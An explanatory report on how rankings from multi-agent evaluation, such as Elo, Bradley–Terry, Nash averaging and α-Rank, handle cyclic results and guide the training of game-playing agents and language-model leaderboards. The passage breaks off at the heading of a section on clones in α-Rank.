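# Using rankings from multi-agent evaluation to guide the training of AI systems and public leaderboards

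## How can a ranking of AI agents guide their training?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal, for example by playing chess, bidding in an auction or answering a user's question. Developers can score some agents individually on a fixed test, but no such test exists for others. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that once agents play far better than any human, the only useful test left is to play them against each other. Researchers therefore run matches between agents and turn the results into a ranking. Developers use that ranking to decide which agents to keep, what to train them against and which one to release, so errors in the ranking can lead to flaws in the agents.

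### Payoff tables, ratings and cycles

Such a ranking is computed from a payoff table, which holds the average result of every agent against every other agent. The agents in the table, called a population, may be rival programs or saved versions of one program. For instance, *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses a table built from 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at successive stages of its training.

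In games with a winner, the entries are usually win probabilities, meaning the share of games one agent would win against another over a very long series. Researchers estimate them from recorded games or simulate new ones. Each row of this invented table for three agents gives one agent's chances against the others.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 70% | 84% |
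| **B** | 30% | – | 70% |
| **C** | 16% | 30% | – |

The order is plain: A is the strongest, then B, then C. An Elo rating condenses a table like this into one number per agent. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the system for chess players, and it has since spread to many sports and to AI. If A's rating is d points higher than B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 200-point lead gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. Only differences in rating matter, so adding 1,000 points to every agent's rating leaves every win probability the same. In the table above, gaps of 147 points between A and B and between B and C reproduce all three win probabilities, so the ratings lose no information.

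The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent a positive strength, and an agent of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a / (a + b). Setting each strength to 10^(rating/400) gives the Elo formula, so the two models are equivalent. People tend to fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results at once, while Elo ratings change after every game by a fixed step (often 16 or 32 points) times the difference between the actual and predicted results. With a step of 32, a favourite with a predicted 76% chance of winning gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

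Now change two of the numbers, so that C usually beats A.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 70% | 30% |
| **B** | 30% | – | 70% |
| **C** | 70% | 30% | – |

If agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no ordering of the three is right. Researchers call results that contain such a cycle intransitive. Elo gives the three agents equal ratings, so it wrongly predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that this happens because Elo's ratings settle once each agent's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, and very different tables of results can have the same totals.

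Cycles also occur among real programs. The same researchers looked at data on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A version that relied on its value network (which estimates who is winning) won 70% of its games against a version that relied on its policy network (which proposes moves). The policy version won every game against another program, Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings for these and five other versions of AlphaGo predicted that the policy version would beat the value version 59% of the time, though it lost 70% of those games.

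### Best responses and equilibria

Game theorists treat a payoff table as a game in its own right, called a meta-game. Two players each choose an agent from the population, the two agents play, and each player receives their agent's payoff. The meta-game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) defines zero-sum games more generally as those in which all players' payoffs add up to zero, and gives chess, Go and several forms of poker as examples.

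In a mixed strategy, a player chooses which agent to send at random with fixed probabilities, such as A half the time and B half the time. A best response is the strategy with the highest average payoff against a given mixture of opponents. Suppose the opponent mixes A and B equally in the second table, and each agent wins half its games against a copy of itself. Then A wins 60% of its games, C 50% and B 40%, so A is the best response.

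A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player and possibly random, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In the first table, both players send A. In the second, both choose among the three agents with equal probability. Every agent wins half its games against that mixture, but if the probabilities were unequal, the opponent could choose an agent that wins more than half.

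*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) explains that two-player zero-sum games can be solved with linear programming, a standard technique, but that there is probably no efficient method for solving games in general. Other games can also have several equilibria. In Murphy's example, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Going to the opera together and going to the football together are both equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which to choose.

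### Where a ranking enters training

Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, saw one principle behind several successes in game-playing AI: developers train a growing population of agents and steer its growth using equilibria or ratings such as Elo. Developers can use a ranking to choose which agents to copy or drop, which opponents to train against, and which saved version to release, and also to supply the reward.

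In population-based training (PBT), many agents train in parallel while altered copies of strong agents replace weak ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with ordinary performance scores, such as points in a video game or the quality of a translation. Where agents compete with each other, a rating can replace the score. Balduzzi and colleagues warned against using Elo for this, because an agent's rating rises when the population gains more copies of an agent it beats.

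Some Go programs used a simpler test with only two contestants. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a new version of AlphaGo Zero had to win more than 55% of its games against its predecessor to replace it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives a milder rule for the program KataGo, at least 100 wins in 200 games. Either rule can fail when agents beat each other in a cycle. In the second table above, C would replace A with a 70% score, B would replace C, and A would replace B, so after three apparent improvements the developers would have the same agent they started with.

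How much this matters depends on the game. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, dropped the test, used its newest version to generate the training games, and still reached superhuman strength. But in chess and Go, both players can see the whole board. Murphy notes that in games with hidden information, such as poker, an agent that trains only against itself can cycle through strategies and end up easy to exploit.

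**Choosing opponents.** An agent learns little from opponents that it always beats or never beats. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game *Quake III Arena*. They updated each agent's Elo rating during training and used it to favour teammates and opponents of similar skill, which kept the outcomes uncertain. The trained agents won more often than strong human players, so a plain Elo rating can be good enough for choosing opponents, at least in that game. It would work poorly for the three agents in the second table, which all have the same rating. Matching by rating would pair A with B and C equally often, though A already beats B and needs practice against C.

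*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a training loop that takes its opponents from the payoff table. The loop repeatedly adds an agent trained against a weighted mixture of the existing ones.

**Supplying the reward.** Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. A reward given only for winning can be too rare to learn from. A five-minute Capture the Flag match involves thousands of actions but gives only one result, at the end. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own internal reward, a set of values for events such as capturing a flag. Population-based training then altered and selected these values along with the agents, according to who won matches, so the match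 results shaped the reward indirectly.

PSRO links ranking and training more closely. The new agent maximises its average payoff against the mixture of opponents, so each opponent's weight determines how much beating it adds to the reward. An opponent with zero weight has no effect on the reward, even if the new agent would lose to it badly.

**Choosing what to release.** Population-based training normally ends by returning the agent with the highest score, which makes sense if there is a best agent. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, in a league of competing versions. According to DeepMind (2019), the league produced a Nash distribution of agents, meaning an equilibrium mixture, to play against professionals. The trade site 9to5Google reported that the final agent was drawn from that mixture. A human opponent who had worked out how to beat one version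 could not count on meeting it again.

### The indirect route through public leaderboards

Developers also train towards rankings they do not control, such as public leaderboards, which list models from many developers in order of performance. Some leaderboards average each model's scores on a set of tasks. Others fit Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes of visitors, who choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt.

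Developers, rather than software, apply a public leaderboard's ranking to training. They check where their model stands, pick the candidate version that seems most likely to rise, and collect training data for the kinds of prompts on which the model loses. This is slower than population-based training and harder to observe from outside, but it is still selection by rating. Few people dispute that evaluations influence research in this way. Balduzzi and colleagues credited ImageNet, a benchmark for image recognition, and the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, with making later breakthroughs possible. They also thought it "all too common" for the choice of tasks to favour particular agents.

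When a leaderboard operator publishes only the ranking, developers can't see the head-to-head results behind it. If those results contain a cycle, the third-place model may regularly beat the first-place one without developers knowing.

Can a ranking that handles cycles work at each of the four points where training uses a ranking? And what does a leaderboard lose by ignoring cycles?

### The hope of combining α-Rank with PSRO

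The main ideas behind using rankings to guide training came from PSRO (2017), Nash averaging (2018) and α-Rank (2019). Nash averaging rates each agent by its result against the equilibrium mixture of the population. α-Rank ranks agents by how much time an evolving population would spend playing each of them.

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested α-Rank only as a way to evaluate agents, using existing data from Go, chess, simulated football and poker. The chess results suggest why it might be useful during training. Of the 56 saved versions of AlphaZero, the last ranked first, but one from about 86% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of versions saved at 89%, 90% and 93%. A developer who assumed that later versions are always stronger would have ranked it below those three.

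In their closing discussion, the researchers predicted that α-Rank would play an important role in evaluation, such as in leaderboards. They put more weight on building it into training, which they called "a natural avenue for future work" because the computation remains feasible with many agents. The paper contains no training experiment to support this proposal.

Muller and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, took it up in the same year by using α-Rank to set the weights in PSRO. Earlier versions of PSRO had used exact or approximate Nash equilibria, which work well in two-player zero-sum games but badly elsewhere, for the reasons given above. α-Rank always gives a single answer, and it applies to games that have many players or are not zero-sum. The team hoped to build a training loop that would work in all of them.

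There were two reasons from the start to be cautious about using α-Rank to guide training. First, α-Rank needs a payoff for every combination of agents, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten agents for each of five players, there are 100,000. Second, Omidshafiei and colleagues explicitly described α-Rank as descriptive. It identifies the agents that tend to survive in an evolving population, but does not prescribe which strategy anyone should play. A training loop has to prescribe which opponents the next agent should learn to beat, and the most likely survivors may not be the right ones.

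## When does a single rating misdescribe a group of agents?

Elo gives Rock, Paper and Scissors equal ratings, which at least favours none of them. Most populations are less balanced, because developers save many versions of one program and companies release several sizes of one language model. When some agents have close variants in the population and others have none, Elo can give different ratings to agents that would otherwise tie.

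### How a clone picks the winner

Suppose the population contains two copies of Rock, one Paper and one Scissors, and every pair plays equally often. Each Rock wins half its games against the other.

| | against Rock | against the clone | against Paper | against Scissors | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | – | 50% | 0% | 100% | 1.5 |
| **Clone of Rock** | 50% | – | 0% | 100% | 1.5 |
| **Paper** | 100% | 100% | – | 0% | 2 |
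| **Scissors** | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 1 |

In a Bradley–Terry fit, Paper's predicted wins must match its actual total of 2. Give both Rocks a strength of 1 and Paper a strength of x. Paper's total is as far above the Rocks' total as Scissors' is below it, so Scissors has a strength of 1/x. Paper's predicted wins against the two Rocks and Scissors then add up to

2 · x/(x + 1) + x²/(x² + 1) = 2

which gives x ≈ 1.70. On the Elo scale, Paper has a rating of about +92, both Rocks have 0 and Scissors has about −92. These ratings predict that Paper beats each Rock 63% of the time and Scissors 74% of the time. The three predictions add up to 2, as they should, but Paper always loses to Scissors.

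The order comes entirely from the clone. Without it, all three agents have a rating of 0. Cloning Scissors instead would put Rock first, and cloning Paper would put Scissors first. Ten copies of Rock would raise Paper's rating to about +384 and its predicted chance of beating Scissors to 99%. Playing more games would not fix this, because the table already contains the exact win probabilities. A training program that copied the top-rated agent and deleted the bottom-rated one would copy Paper and delete Scissors, the only agent that beats it.

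Balduzzi and colleagues gave an example with the same structure, in which the favored agent in each uneven pairing wins 99% of the time. They averaged each agent's results instead of fitting ratings. This method also falsely ranks the agent in Paper's position above the clones, though the margin, about 200 Elo points, is different.

### The part of a table that a rating can express

The same researchers worked out how much of a payoff table a rating can represent. Their method first converts each win probability p into the rating gap that would predict it, 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). If one rating per agent fits the table perfectly, A's rating lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C for any three agents.

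When the gaps don't add up, the table splits into a rating part and a cyclic part. Each agent's rating is its average gap, counting a gap of 0 against itself. The differences between these ratings form the rating part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. Here is an invented example with three agents.

| | win probability | gap in Elo points | rating part | cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
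| **A against B** | 70% | 150 | 70 | +80 |
| **B against C** | 70% | 150 | 70 | +80 |
| **A against C** | 59% | 60 | 140 | −80 |

A's average gap is (0 + 150 + 60) / 3 = 70, B's is 0 and C's is −70. Subtracting the differences between these averages from the actual gaps leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which A has an 80-point advantage over B, B over C, and C over A. Each agent's advantage and disadvantage in this cycle cancel out, so averaging over opponents can't reveal them.

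A beats both of the others in this table, so the results contain no cycle. They still have a cyclic part, which makes the ratings inaccurate. The ratings predict that A beats C 69% of the time, but the true figure is 59%. A larger cyclic part can make the ratings predict the wrong winner as well as the wrong odds.

Any such table splits in exactly one way into ratings and a cyclic part, according to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024). With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairings. The ratings account for n − 1 independent numbers, since only their differences matter, and the cyclic part accounts for the other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. For ten agents, that means 9 numbers for the ratings and 36 for the cyclic part. The cyclic part may be tiny in practice, but its size can't be determined from the ratings.

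One remedy is to give each agent more numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed multidimensional Elo, which in its simplest form adds two coordinates, u and v, to each agent's rating r. The predicted gap between A and B becomes

r(A) − r(B) + u(A)·v(B) − v(A)·u(B)

The new terms place the agents on a plane. If their ratings are equal, each agent beats those up to half a turn anticlockwise from it, so three evenly spaced agents can form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. For the Go programs whose cycle Elo had misjudged, the method correctly predicted the favourite in all three pairings. It also predicted that the value-network version of AlphaGo would beat the policy-network version 72% of the time, close to the actual 70%. But the method gives each agent three numbers, which are harder to turn into a ranking than one.

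### Wrong orders without a cycle

A single rating can also fail when the agents have a clear order. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) studied three players, of whom the first beats both others and the second beats the third. Suppose the first player wins 55% of its games against each opponent, and the second wins 95% of its games against the third. The players' win rates against their two opponents then add up to 1.10, 1.40 and 0.50. Elo has to match these totals, so it rates the second player about 77 points above the first. It therefore predicts that the second player will beat the first 61% of the time, when the actual rate is 45%.

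Elo can wrongly rank the second-best of three players first if that player beats the weakest often enough. If the best player beats each of the others with probability g, and the second-best beats the weakest with probability d, Elo ranks the second-best player first whenever d is greater than 3g − 1. When g is 55%, this happens if d is above 65%. The error can't happen once g reaches two thirds.

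Human judgements can produce the same reversal. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who choose between pairs of answers and pay more attention to some differences than to others. If they look closely at B and C but only glance at A, they will favour B over C by a much larger margin than they favour A over either. Bradley–Terry can then rate B above A, even though most people prefer A to both.

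Bertrand and colleagues proposed rating each player by strength and consistency. A consistent player reliably beats weaker players and reliably loses to stronger ones. Their method puts their three players in the right order, but *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives a four-player example in which both Elo and the strength score reverse the second and third players. The paper restores the correct order by transforming the payoffs before fitting Elo.

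Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry ratings to visitors' votes, shows a milder version of the problem. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.8 million of its votes on 129 models, cast in 2023 and 2024. Votes between closely related models were more one-sided than the ratings predicted. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by the two models' results against the same other models.

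Near-copies behave alike in most ways, so a vote between them depends on the few details in which they differ. Votes between unrelated models are less predictable because they also depend on matters of taste. Bakshi and colleagues estimated that the true gap between two versions of the same model was 1.37 times the gap in their ratings, which raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. For different sizes of model from the same generation, it was 1.26 times. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also suggested a larger gap than the ratings showed, but with less certainty.

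Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the correction hardly matters to a visitor who wants to know which models are good. It matters more to a developer who wants to know how much better a new version is than the old one, because the uncorrected ratings understate the difference.

### Cycles that come from how agents play

These errors can all occur without a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A cycle can come from the agents' strategies, from whoever judges them, or from playing too few games, and each cause calls for a different response.

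The cycle in rock-paper-scissors comes from strategy. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) made the first broad attempt to find out how common such cycles are. They proposed that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing skill and width the amount of cycling. The top is narrow at both ends because the best strategies have few weaknesses to exploit and the worst lose to almost everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles are similar in strength and each is good against some and bad against others.

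There is also a proof that long games contain enormous cycles. It uses strategies that treat their opening moves as a code. Each strategy signals its own number, then both players look up on a shared list which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. The list can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle. Go leaves enough room for signalling to create a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play like this, so the proof doesn't show how often cycles occur among agents that try to win.

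The researchers built about 1,000 agents for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. They used standard search programs, varied how far ahead each one looked, and added some that tried to lose. For *StarCraft II*, they used existing agents from DeepMind's AlphaStar.

The researchers then sorted the agents into layers. The agents in the payoff table's Nash equilibrium formed the top layer. The researchers removed them, found the equilibrium of the rest, and repeated this until no agents remained. If a layer has one agent, no other agent left in the table beats it. A large layer contains agents that make up for each other's weaknesses. In all nine real games, the layers were largest at middling strength. In Blotto, a game invented for theory in which players divide troops between battlefields, the layers instead kept growing as the agents got stronger.

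The shape affected training. The researchers began with a few of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the others on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but those above a certain size, which depended on the game, nearly always reached the strongest agent.

If cycles are rarer among top agents, a single rating would describe those agents better, but the evidence is limited. The researchers chose the search programs and their settings, and other agents might cycle more or less. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same spinning-top shape in games between people, grouped by Elo rating. However, the cycle between Zen and two versions of AlphaGo involved strong programs, and in a card-game study, 15% of trios formed a cycle.

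How well a single rating describes players also depends on the game. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 1.7 million *StarCraft II* tournament games and 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. The chess players had a clear order once the analysis kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. The *StarCraft* players looked less clearly ordered than the chess players, even when the analysis kept only pairs with more than 200 games.

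### Language models at the poker table

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models available in February 2026 on chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. The rules decide who wins each game, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

In the poker tournament, each pair of the ten models played 20,000 hands. The organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice, swapping the seats the second time, so that neither model benefited from better cards. The models played in runs of 100 hands. They could read the history of the run, including the opponent's cards from earlier hands, and adapt to the opponent's habits. The main score was big blinds (a fixed compulsory bet) won per 100 hands.

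GPT-5.2 won the most money (+46.6) and won most of its matches against every other model. Among the models below it, those that won more money did not always win more matches. Grok 4 finished third with +27.1 but came out ahead in only three of its nine pairings. It placed third because of large wins against a few opponents, especially GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini finished last with −94.9, yet it won 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash and 65% against Gemini 3 Pro.

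Average winnings, like Bradley–Terry ratings, depend on which models are in the tournament. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of the net losses of the four models that lost money, so a model's score depends heavily on how much it won from GPT-5 mini. Adding a second copy of GPT-5 mini would probably have raised Grok 4's average further, even if Grok 4 played no better.

These upsets do not establish a cycle. GPT-5 mini lost to all seven non-Gemini models, so there would be a cycle if either Gemini model beat any of those seven. Whether there is a cycle could also depend on whether the payoff table records matches won or money won, because a player can win most matches by small amounts and lose the rest heavily.

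The order of the models also changed between games. Gemini 3 Pro was first in chess and Werewolf but eighth in poker. A single rating for "game-playing ability" would hide this even if the order within each game were perfectly clear.

### Cycles that come from too few games

The Werewolf results show how easily chance can create a cycle. Eight models played 31,472 games in teams, with two secret werewolves trying to outlast the other six players. For every pair of models, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted how often each had the better result in games they shared, then drew an arrow from the model with more wins to the one with fewer. The full graph contained no cycles.

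They then drew random samples of 1,000 games from the same data and rebuilt the graph for each one. These samples contained about two cycles on average, while samples as large as the full dataset averaged 0.047 cycles. Anyone who stopped after 1,000 games would probably have found cycles and might have looked for a strategic explanation. But the graph combines all the roles, so it can't rule out cycles among models playing a particular role.

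Chance is most likely to produce cycles when agents are close in strength. If three agents are equally strong and luck decides each pairing, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is one in four.

Counting the circles in a table is simple, as Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, explain. If no pairing is tied, a trio either forms a circle or contains one agent that beats the other two. An agent with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 trios. With n agents, the number of circular trios is therefore

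n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all agents

The eight Werewolf models beat 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the others. One model beat both of the others in 21 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 56 trios. That is every possible trio, so there are no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

This count doesn't distinguish lasting cycles from those that arise by chance. Pokharel and colleagues point out that one method could report the same cycle every time, while another could produce a different cycle-free order on each run. They asked three language models to compare pairs of people in need of housing or emergency care, and combined the answers into rankings. Llama's answers contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run. Checking for noise therefore requires repeating the comparisons, because a cycle that comes from strategy should persist, while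 one that comes from chance should usually disappear.

### Cycles that come from the judge

Repeating the comparisons does not remove every cycle that is unrelated to strategy. When a person or an AI system judges which answer is better, the judge's own habits can repeatedly produce a cycle.

Voters who are each consistent can produce a cycle when their preferences are combined. Suppose a third of voters prefer A to B to C, a third prefer B to C to A, and a third prefer C to A to B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The same can happen with one voter and three kinds of prompt, if A is best at one kind, B at another and C at the third.

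*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* measured the cyclic part of 15,001 decisive human votes on 74 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. The researchers then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes and simulated new votes from them. The cyclic part of the simulated votes, which could only come from chance, averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only one simulation in twenty. Chance therefore doesn't explain all of the measured cycling, but it could account for more than half. Since the votes mix many people and prompts, they can't be used to tell whether any individual voter was inconsistent.

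Other studies of language models also suggest that the cyclic part is small. Bakshi and colleagues found that models designed to capture cycles predicted new Chatbot Arena votes hardly any better than Bradley–Terry. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), 11 language models debated each other in pairs, and the results were more than 98% free of cycles. However, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a mixed result for an early set of Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4 beat every other selected model, but the models as a whole had no consistent order, so a leaderboard based on those votes would have a clear winner but no reliable ranking of the rest.

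AI judges are less consistent on individual prompts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge compared answers from three models, two at a time, and the study counted the prompts on which it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, or the reverse. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4% of prompts when the three models were far apart in ability and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23% of prompts whichever models were compared, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each comparison.

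Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, partly caused the circles. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of prompts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The researchers reduced the bias by asking about every pair in both orders and averaging the results, which reduced circles for GPT-4-Turbo but not for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some circles remained even on prompts where GPT-4-Turbo's preferences did not depend on the order. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the position bias but increased the number of circles.

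Most of the cyclic part disappeared in the overall win rates, where Xu and colleagues found no cycle among 20 models after averaging both orders. But some remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under a single rating, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Even small departures like this can matter when a leaderboard compares every model with the same baseline. In the invented table with the 80-point cyclic part, using C as the baseline puts B (70%) ahead of A (59%), even though A beats B. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models in turn as the baseline, producing 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% kept the same place between any two rankings.

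A leaderboard's operators could remove the prompts on which the judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues instead compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. Together with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The order no longer depends on a single baseline model, but each model's rating still depends on which other models are included, so adding a copy of one model can change the ratings.

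## How do Nash averaging and α-Rank deal with cycles?

Nash averaging and α-Rank start from the same payoff table as Elo, but they don't count every opponent equally. Nash averaging rates agents by their results against the population's equilibrium mixture, and α-Rank rates them by how much time an evolving population would spend playing them. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, both methods rate the three agents equally, as Elo does, but their ratings differ from Elo's once a copy of one agent is added.

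### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a rating that copies could not distort, that made sense in simple cases, and that changed little when the results changed little. Nash averaging meets the first two goals, but a small change in the results can still change the rating a lot.

Nash averaging first converts each win probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are the earlier rating gaps on a different scale. These log-odds are the payoffs of a zero-sum meta-game. At equilibrium, each player's mixture of agents at least breaks even against every agent in the population.

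Log-odds are infinite when one agent always wins, so for the earlier population of Rock, its clone, Paper and Scissors, we count a certain win as +1 and a certain loss as −1. At equilibrium, Paper and Scissors each have a weight of 1/3. The two Rocks can split the remaining third in any proportion, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

Nash averaging picks the equilibrium with the most entropy, which measures how evenly a mixture spreads its weight. For weights p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

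−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Putting the whole third on one Rock gives an entropy of 1.58 bits, and splitting it equally between the two Rocks gives 1.92 bits, the maximum. The weights are therefore 1/6 for each Rock and 1/3 each for Paper and Scissors.

An agent's rating is its average payoff against this mixture:

- Rock and its clone: 0 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 0
- Paper: 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0
- Scissors: −1/6 − 1/6 + 1/3 = 0

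Every agent has a rating of zero, as it did before the clone was added. Ten copies of Rock would not change the ratings either, because they would share the same one-third probability.

Nash averaging depends on there being only one equilibrium with the highest entropy, which *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves as follows. In a two-player zero-sum game, any blend of two equilibrium mixtures is also an equilibrium mixture. If two different mixtures tied for the highest entropy, a blend of them would have higher entropy still, so no such tie is possible. Both players in the meta-game choose from the same agents on the same terms, so they also arrive at the same mixture.

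If a single rating per agent fits the table perfectly, Nash averaging puts all the weight on the best agent, or splits it equally if several tie for best. Each agent's rating is then its result against the best agent. In the report's first table, where A beats B 70% of the time and C 84% of the time, the Nash ratings in Elo points are 0 for A, −147 for B and about −290 for C, which are almost exactly the Elo gaps.

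The order below the top can be stranger when the table has a cyclic part. In the earlier example with an 80-point cyclic part, A beat B by 150 points and C by 60, while B beat C by 150. A beats both, so it takes all the weight, and the ratings are 0 for A, −60 for C and −150 for B. C is second, though it loses 70% of its games to B. That result doesn't affect the ratings because neither B nor C is in the equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues called Nash "a harsh master" and doubted that such an adversarial view was right for purposes such as choosing a sequence of training tasks.

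They also showed that the ratings can change abruptly. In one of their examples, converted here to win rates, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are nearly level. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the three form a cycle and all are rated zero. If C wins 49.9%, A beats both of the others and takes all the weight, so B's rating drops by about 260 Elo points even though none of B's own results has changed.

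Although the ratings jump in this example, the old mixture of half A and half C is still almost unbeatable after the change, so a developer who used it as a team of opponents would lose very little. Balduzzi and colleagues mentioned a smoothed form of equilibrium that is steadier, but adding copies of an agent can change its result.

### α-Rank

α-Rank borrows its model from evolutionary biology. Imagine a crowd of m individuals, each of whom plays one agent from the population. (Omidshafiei and colleagues used 50 in their small examples.) To begin with, everyone plays the same agent. Very rarely, one individual, the mutant, switches to a different agent at random.

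The model then repeatedly draws two individuals, and the first may copy the second. The chance of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(α × (own payoff − other's payoff)))

The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. If α is 0, individuals copy each other with probability 1/2, regardless of payoffs. If α is large, they almost always copy a more successful individual and almost never a less successful one. Mutations are so rare that a new agent either takes over the population or dies out before another appears.

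Let d be the mutant's payoff against the agent that everyone else plays, minus that agent's payoff against the mutant. Whenever the number of mutants changes, it is e^(−αd) times as likely to fall as to rise. Following this random walk from one mutant to a crowd of m gives the probability of a takeover:

ρ = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

If d is zero, the formula becomes 1/m, since each individual is equally likely to be the one whose agent spreads. This table shows the result for m = 50 and two agents that win 70% and 30% of their games against each other, so d is 0.4 or −0.4.

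| α | stronger mutant takes over | weaker mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2% | 2% |
| **0.1** | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| **1** | 33% | about one in a billion |
| **10** | 98% | practically never |

The crowd now jumps from one agent to another. With n agents, each of the other n − 1 is equally likely to be the next mutant, so the chance of jumping from agent i to agent j is ρ for that pair divided by n − 1. Otherwise the crowd stays where it is. This process is a Markov chain, because the next step depends only on the current state. As long as α is finite, the crowd can get from any agent to any other, so the share of time it spends on each settles to a fixed value, wherever it started. These shares are the chain's stationary distribution, and α-Rank uses them as the agents' scores.

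When α is large, the model depends only on which agent wins, not on the margin, and it reduces to a response graph. For two-player games between interchangeable agents, each point in the graph is an agent, and an arrow leads from it to every agent that beats it. With more players, or players in different roles, α-Rank uses a separate population for each player. Each point is then a combination of agents, one per player, and an arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player would gain by making that switch. Ties have arrows in both directions.

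The crowd follows the arrows until it enters a sink component, a set of points that no arrow leads out of. Within the set, you can follow arrows from any point to any other. Agents outside it score zero in the limit. If a sink component contains just one combination, no player can gain by switching, so that combination is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

A game can have more than one sink component. In Omidshafiei and colleagues' version of the couple's evening out, for example, each of the two shared destinations is a sink. With an infinite α, the crowds would stay forever in whichever sink they reached first. A large but finite α leaves a tiny chance of crossing over, and α-Rank gives each sink a score of 0.5. The researchers recommended starting with a small α and multiplying it repeatedly until the ranking stopped changing.

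### What a clone does to α-Rank

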